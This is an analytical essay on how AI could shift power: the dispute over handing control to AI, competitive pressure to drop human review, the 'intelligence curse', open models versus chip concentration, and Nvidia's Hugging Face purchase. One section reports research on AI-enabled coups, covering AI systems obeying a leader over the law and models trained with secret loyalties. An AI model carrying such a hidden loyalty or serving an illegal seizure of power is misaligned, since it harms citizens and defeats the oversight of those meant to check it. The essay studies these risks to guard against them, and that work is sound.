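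Amodei answered within hours, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should never trade away self-determination for efficiency or security. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he considers handing government to AI "a terrible idea" but has mixed views on letting it complete tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thinks some of these uses would save many lives, while others might have to slow down or stop so that people can adjust to losing their jobs.

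The distinction is reasonable and fits some of Amodei's earlier remarks. A passenger in a self-driving car hasn't given up the right to vote. The distinction fits the imagined economy less well, since deciding who gets what is a large part of government. Amodei had offered that economy only as a possibility, but The Straits Times notes that his reply didn't address his earlier remarks. Castro (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Axios stood by its report.

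Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", as Mills (2026) quotes him in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, sided with him. The charge is partly fair, because OpenAI and Meta also sell agents that do more and more without supervision. OpenAI partly answered the charge on 30 November by proposing limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

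The two sides are closer than the quarrel suggests. Castro reports that Altman had also called a gradual handover "a terrible idea". All of them stood to gain from looking like the defender of humanity, and Anthropic had listed its shares only a week earlier. Dean Ball, who works for Anthropic's rival OpenAI, told Mills that expecting a handover was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, but that not all of them think it would be good. Reports of a "consensus" can easily conflate predicting a handover with wanting one. According to Zvi in *Being Against Handoverism*, Jan Leike, a prominent safety researcher at Anthropic, has publicly rejected the idea.

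### Whether competition would erase the line

Amodei's distinction is harder to maintain when many organisations automate tasks at once. In *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture published by OpenAI that gives his own views, Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and invest money better than people can. If human involvement only slows the company down, its owners have a strong reason to "take their hands off the wheel". If every company does the same, people no longer run the economy, even though none of the owners decided to hand it over.

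Thin profit margins can almost force a company to stop having people review its AI's decisions. Suppose a company spends $96 for every $100 it earns, and human review adds 6% to its costs. It then spends nearly $102 to earn $100. Unless customers will pay extra for human review, the company has to drop it or close. A law requiring every competitor to keep human review would solve the problem within one country, because all their costs and prices would rise together.

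Countries have no government above them to impose such a rule. Amodei's remark about autonomous weapons shows how this could undermine his distinction, since controlling the use of force is one of a government's main functions. If democracies have to automate it whenever an adversary does, the adversary decides how much control people keep. Altman acknowledges the same difficulty. Business Today reports that he thinks preventing a handover would require companies to account for competitive pressure and for both accidental and deliberate transfers of control.

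A practical test is whether people could take the work back. A city with self-driving taxis can still change the speed limit, ban the taxis or hire drivers. The imaginary tax authority can't easily return to its old methods, because it has no inspectors left and nobody else understands the rules. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears this outcome more than killer robots. In comments that Castro quotes, he imagines that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science.

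By this standard, automation is compatible with self-government as long as enough people keep the skills and authority to step in. The colonoscopy studies suggest that doctors can recover or retain such skills, at least over a year or two. But keeping people in practice costs money and brings no immediate return, so competition will tend to eliminate it unless the law requires it.

Some people doubt that any such arrangement would last. Zvi argues that every alternative to a handover is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence, and that "no handover" is a wish without a plan. He reports that Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, hopes to keep people in control by using trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others. But Barak believes this would require capping the pace of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to do that.

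Zvi may be too pessimistic about tasks that a single country can regulate, such as tax collection or medicine. His argument is stronger for weapons and AI research, where a rival's advantage could be decisive. It also applies more to AGI than to specialised systems. A polyp detector makes hospitals slightly less dependent on one skill, while a system that met OpenAI's charter definition, by outperforming people at most economically valuable work, would make employers and governments less dependent on nearly everyone. Building such a system can therefore remove one of the main reasons governments have had to listen to people, even if its developer sincerely opposes handing over government.

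## Who gains power from AGI, and whether open models spread it

Even if humans keep control of AI systems, most people could lose power if only a few hold that control. In September 2026 Sam Altman warned that AI could go very badly if humans lost control of the future to AI, or if power concentrated in a single person or company, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI also opposes leaving power to a few companies, governments or individuals. In November the company said that many AI companies should be able to succeed, with no sole winner, according to Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'*.

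OpenAI's intentions matter less than what AGI would make possible. Few organisations can afford to build it. Those that own it might stop needing workers, and a small group with enough AI labour might not even need soldiers and officials. Zuckerberg and other advocates of open models think publishing them would spread this power.

### What it costs to compete

Tom's Hardware reported after first-quarter results that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026. Amazon and Alphabet have since increased their planned spending. Much of the money buys chips and data centres, though some pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

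The companies best known for their models earn far less than that. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. In September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion, weeks after another report put it above $40 billion. All three figures are unaudited and project a full year from recent sales. Even if Anthropic's figure and the higher OpenAI figure are right, the two companies together earn less than a fifth of what the four giants planned to spend. Both companies therefore depend on investors, including Nvidia and some of those giants.

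Costs may rise much further. In 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projected that, on current trends, the largest models of 2030 would need investments of hundreds of billions of dollars and 1,000 times the computing power of those of 2025. Very few companies and not many governments could pay for that.

High costs have not produced a monopoly so far. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capabilities index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model has led for as long since. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the typical leader held it for about seven weeks.

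The count of leader changes makes the competition look broader than it is, because it tracks models, so a company that overtakes its own model adds a change. All the record-holders in Epoch AI's table come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Epoch also found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Competition among three companies lets customers choose a supplier, but it doesn't give anyone outside those companies a say in what to build.

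AISI's comparison of Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro showed that prices have fallen. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* compares the cost of a debugging task that takes a software engineer an hour. The engineer costs $50 to $100, while GPT-5, if it can do the task, costs $1 to $10. A small business can therefore buy far more AI than it could a few years ago, but it has even less chance of training a leading model.

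### When owners no longer need workers

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that states and companies look after people both because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or rebelling. A state that taxes earnings gains from good schools and honest courts because they make its citizens more productive. Technology companies offer engineers free meals and laundry because a competitor might otherwise hire them.

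If AI did the work more cheaply than people, the state would no longer earn back what it spent on schools, even though many parents would still want a human teacher for their children. Kulveit and colleagues made a similar argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, mostly about humanity losing influence to AI. Drago and Laine are more concerned with which people would gain power. They expect those who own a lot of capital when AI replaces labour to keep their advantage, because money would buy superhuman work in any field and talented newcomers could no longer catch up.

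They compare AGI to oil, which can make a government rich without an educated public. But oil states vary widely in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each took in just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat in power from the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

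The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, attribute the difference to the threats rulers face. Oman's government shared its wealth because it feared a mass revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would work against a state with AGI, which could detect unrest early and defend itself with drones. They also point out that rulers who share under pressure can stop when the pressure ends.

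They have more hope for strong democratic institutions, such as those Norway had before it found oil. Norway's oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Paying out 3% a year would give each Norwegian about $9,000, far below a normal wage there, so even the most successful resource fund in the world could not replace its citizens' pay today. Shares in AI companies might grow faster, though, and AI might make goods cheaper.

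Oil states can also encourage other industries, which gives them a reason to educate people. Saudi Arabia is trying to diversify in this way as the world approaches peak oil production. AI would not run out, so a government funded by it would have less reason to diversify.

Unlike oil, which is profitable because deposits are scarce, AI might not earn its developers much profit. If several companies sold similar AI, competition could push prices close to cost. The money would then go to the owners of whatever was still scarce, perhaps chips, land or electricity. Workers would be no better off, but the new rentiers might not be the AI developers, as Drago and Laine expect them to be.

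One online commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* found the scenario implausible for another reason. It seems to assume that AI could do every job, including those at companies able to make weapons, without itself becoming dangerous. This is a good objection to the idea of a rigid society that lasts for generations. It is less damaging to the claim about incentives, because those incentives could change policy well before AI did every job.

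Governments already collect figures that could help test that claim. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average revenue of states in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75%. Drago and Laine would treat a shift towards a similar dependence on revenue from AI companies as a sign that the curse was taking hold. But a country that taxed AI profits heavily to pay for pensions would show the same shift.

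### Taking power with fewer people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers a faster way for a few people to gain power. Until now, anyone seizing a state illegally has needed help from soldiers, police and officials, but AI systems could replace them.

An illegal order is less likely to succeed if it needs more people to carry it out. Suppose it needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of refusing in a way that stops it. If they decide independently, the chance that the order succeeds is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. If AI does the rest and only ten people have to agree, the chance is 90%. Real people influence one another, so a large organisation offers less protection than it would if they decided independently, but every post that AI fills still removes someone who might have refused.

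Davidson and his co-authors worry about three situations. A head of state or company might deploy AI systems that obeyed them personally instead of the law. Someone involved in training a model might give it a secret loyalty that would persist after other institutions adopted the model. Or a few people might have exclusive use of systems far more capable than anyone else's.

Nobody has yet replaced an army or a civil service with AI, so this is all a forecast. But the group would need only enough AI labour to run the institutions that keep a government in power, not the whole economy. A system that met OpenAI's definition of AGI could presumably do much of that work, even if its developer had built it for businesses.

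### Equal weights, unequal chips

Publishing a model's weights gives everyone access to the same capability, but they need chips to use it. Suppose a university and a large company download the same model. If the university can run 20 copies at once, a company with 1,000 times as many chips can run 20,000.

| | University | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Copies running at once | 20 | 20,000 |
| One-hour tasks finished per day | 480 | 480,000 |
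| Chance of solving an easy problem, if each copy succeeds half the time | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| Chance of solving a hard problem, if each copy succeeds once in 1,000 tries | 2% | Over 99.99% |

(The last two rows allow each copy one independent attempt.)

If the university has 300 tasks a day, it can do all of them, and the company's extra copies make no difference to it. The extra copies don't matter for the easy problem either. On the hard problem, the company will almost certainly succeed at the first attempt, while the university will need about 50 rounds on average. If solving the problem leads to a patent or reveals a weakness in a competitor's software, the company will nearly always solve it first.

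Before the release, the university could not run the model. Now it can attempt any task that the company can, but it supplies only 0.1% of their combined AI labour, because the amount each can use is proportional to its chips.

A more efficient model would not change the ratio. If both could run ten times as many copies, the university would have 200 and the company 200,000. The gain could still help the university a great deal, because 200 copies could cover needs that 20 could not. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists an October 2026 estimate that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents based on frontier models at once. With efficient open models, the same memory could run billions.

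Large companies already have huge numbers of potential AI workers. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million of them. Jensen Huang has suggested that Nvidia might one day have 75,000 employees and 7.5 million agents. In *100 AI agents per worker*, Sreedharan (2026) expects such workforces to appear first in places with plenty of infrastructure, which would widen their gap with other places.

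The example exaggerates the company's advantage in one respect, because 1,000 times as many copies rarely produce 1,000 times as much useful work. Software developers found that extra code piled up waiting for people to review it. If output grew only with the square root of the number of copies, the company would produce about 32 times as much as the university.

Small organisations can also work together. A thousand universities like this one would together have as many copies as the company, and volunteers have built large open-source projects by dividing up the work. But the universities would have to agree on what to do, whereas the company's managers can decide for the whole company. The company may also have a better model of its own, since open models still trail the best closed ones.

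### Dependence on chips, data and platforms

In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in Nature in 2024, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West examine the data, labour, software and computing power behind a model as well as the model itself. They accept that openness can let people inspect, reuse and extend AI, but conclude that it does not by itself reduce the concentration of power, because a few large companies control much of what people need to build a model and offer it to the public.

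Openness can even strengthen those companies. Meta created PyTorch, a widely used set of free tools for building AI. When outsiders write software with it, Meta can easily use their work, and it can hire people who already know its tools. Widder and colleagues also object that companies invoke openness to influence regulation, relying on the good reputation of open-source software even though their AI systems work differently.

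Since 2024, control over models has spread more than control over hardware. Several of the best open models now come from companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai, which are much smaller than Meta or Google. Yet they too need advanced chips, which American rules make harder for them to get. The argument by Widder and colleagues is therefore stronger for chips than for models.

#### Nvidia and Hugging Face

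On 3 September 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Hugging Face hosts more than three million open-weight models and is used by 18 million developers, according to *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (The Indian Express, 2026). The deal would give the company that sells most AI hardware control over the main place where people find open models.

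Huang promised that Hugging Face would continue to support every model builder and other companies' chips, and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's hardware. Critics on social media replied that Nvidia could keep this promise and still make models run fastest on its own chips. If the platform's engineers tuned each new model for Nvidia's chips first, an equally good chip from a rival such as AMD would look slower. Rival chip designers, who use Hugging Face to test and improve their products, may become reluctant to rely on it.

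Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that officials at the US Justice Department have been asking if the purchase would give Nvidia control over one of the main channels for distributing AI. They have also looked at Nvidia's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. The inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing and may lead to nothing.

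Nvidia could not take back models that people have already downloaded, and other sites could host copies. It would still have influence because most developers will use the site where they already find models, data and tools.

### What openness does secure

Open weights let a company run a model on its own machines, so it doesn't lose access if the supplier withdraws the model. OpenAI, for instance, announced that it would withdraw its models from the coding tool Cursor in November 2026, because SpaceX had bought Cursor's parent company and OpenAI was not sure that SpaceX would respect its contract.

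Being able to switch to an open model helps even firms that keep using a closed one, because it limits what the supplier can charge. Suppose a firm pays $100,000 a year for a closed model that is worth $1 million to it. If the firm had no alternative, the supplier could raise the price almost to $1 million. But if the firm could run an equally useful open model for $150,000, and switching would cost $30,000, it would leave once the price rose above $180,000.

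Openness also gives users local control of both the model and their data. A small country, for example, could adapt a model to a language that large developers neglect. Outsiders can examine an open model too, which is how researchers found that random rewards improved Qwen's mathematics. They might also look for the secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues fear, but finding one among billions of numbers would be difficult, and a government could secretly run a different version from the published one.

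These are real gains in power for users, but they do not help everyone. An employer can replace a worker with a free model as easily as with an expensive one, and perhaps sooner. In the earlier example of the claims assessor, openness would let the agency keep money it would otherwise have paid an AI developer, but it would not raise her wage. Openness also gives criminals the same capabilities, so spreading power more widely does not always make people safer.

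### Other ways to spread power

Altman has suggested giving everyone a share of access to AGI, an idea known as "universal basic compute". Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, mock the assumption that a chance to direct a big supercomputer would meet people's needs. The shares would also be small. If the world's roughly eight billion people equally shared the 33 to 171 million frontier agents in Epoch's estimate, each agent would be split among 50 to 250 people. Efficient open models would let many more people have a personal agent. Poor people might still have to sell their shares to buy food, which would concentrate computing power again.

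Governments could instead buy chips and lend them to universities, small firms and public services. This would complement open models, which are of little use to people without hardware. A $10 billion programme would equal only 1.4% of what the four giants planned to spend in 2026, so it could not compete with them in every area. It could pay for independent tests of their models, or for specialised projects in medicine or climate science. But governments would probably buy many of the chips from Nvidia, and officials would gain influence over which research went ahead.

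A shared international laboratory would go further. Supporters often cite CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund together. Countries that built AGI jointly would have less reason to race one another and could share the results. But the laboratory might become the greatest concentration of AI power in the world. Its members would need to stop any one government from taking it over, for example by requiring four of five members to approve each major training run and by placing data centres in several countries. Even then, countries outside the group could reasonably fear the members.

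Competition law could preserve a choice of suppliers by blocking mergers or stopping dominant firms from punishing customers who buy elsewhere. Kirkwood (2025), in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*, reports that authorities in the United States, Britain, the EU, France, South Korea and China have all opened inquiries into Nvidia. Britain's regulator identified more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six companies. But by December 2025 most of these efforts had stalled, and Kirkwood thought they were at further risk because governments were eager to build AI infrastructure.

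Competition can also conflict with safety. Amodei wants leading developers to agree on a maximum pace, but competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. A government that wanted both competition and a slower pace could set the limit itself or grant a narrow exemption. It would have to make sure the exemption did not let the leading companies keep out new competitors.

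| Remedy | What it would spread | What could stay concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Open models | Access to a capability | Chips, platforms and the newest models |
| Universal basic compute | Some use of AI | Ownership of the hardware |
| Public compute | Access for researchers and small firms | Most computing power |
| Shared international laboratory | Control among member states | Capability, inside one institution |
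| Competition law | Choice of supplier | The owners' advantage over workers |
| National wealth fund | Income from AI | Control of the fund |

None of these would reliably stop a leader who already commands a state's AI systems. To guard against such a leader, Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers train models to refuse to help anyone, including the developer's own executives, seize power illegally. They also want independent auditors to check models for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to have access to advanced systems so that no single office monopolises them. A legislature and a supreme court, for instance, could use AI of similar strength to check the executive's actions.

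A country could also keep people in the posts where a refusal matters most, such as those with the power to order arrests or the use of force. This would cost money and might make the state slower than its rivals, and the officials would need to understand the systems around them well enough to recognise an illegal order.
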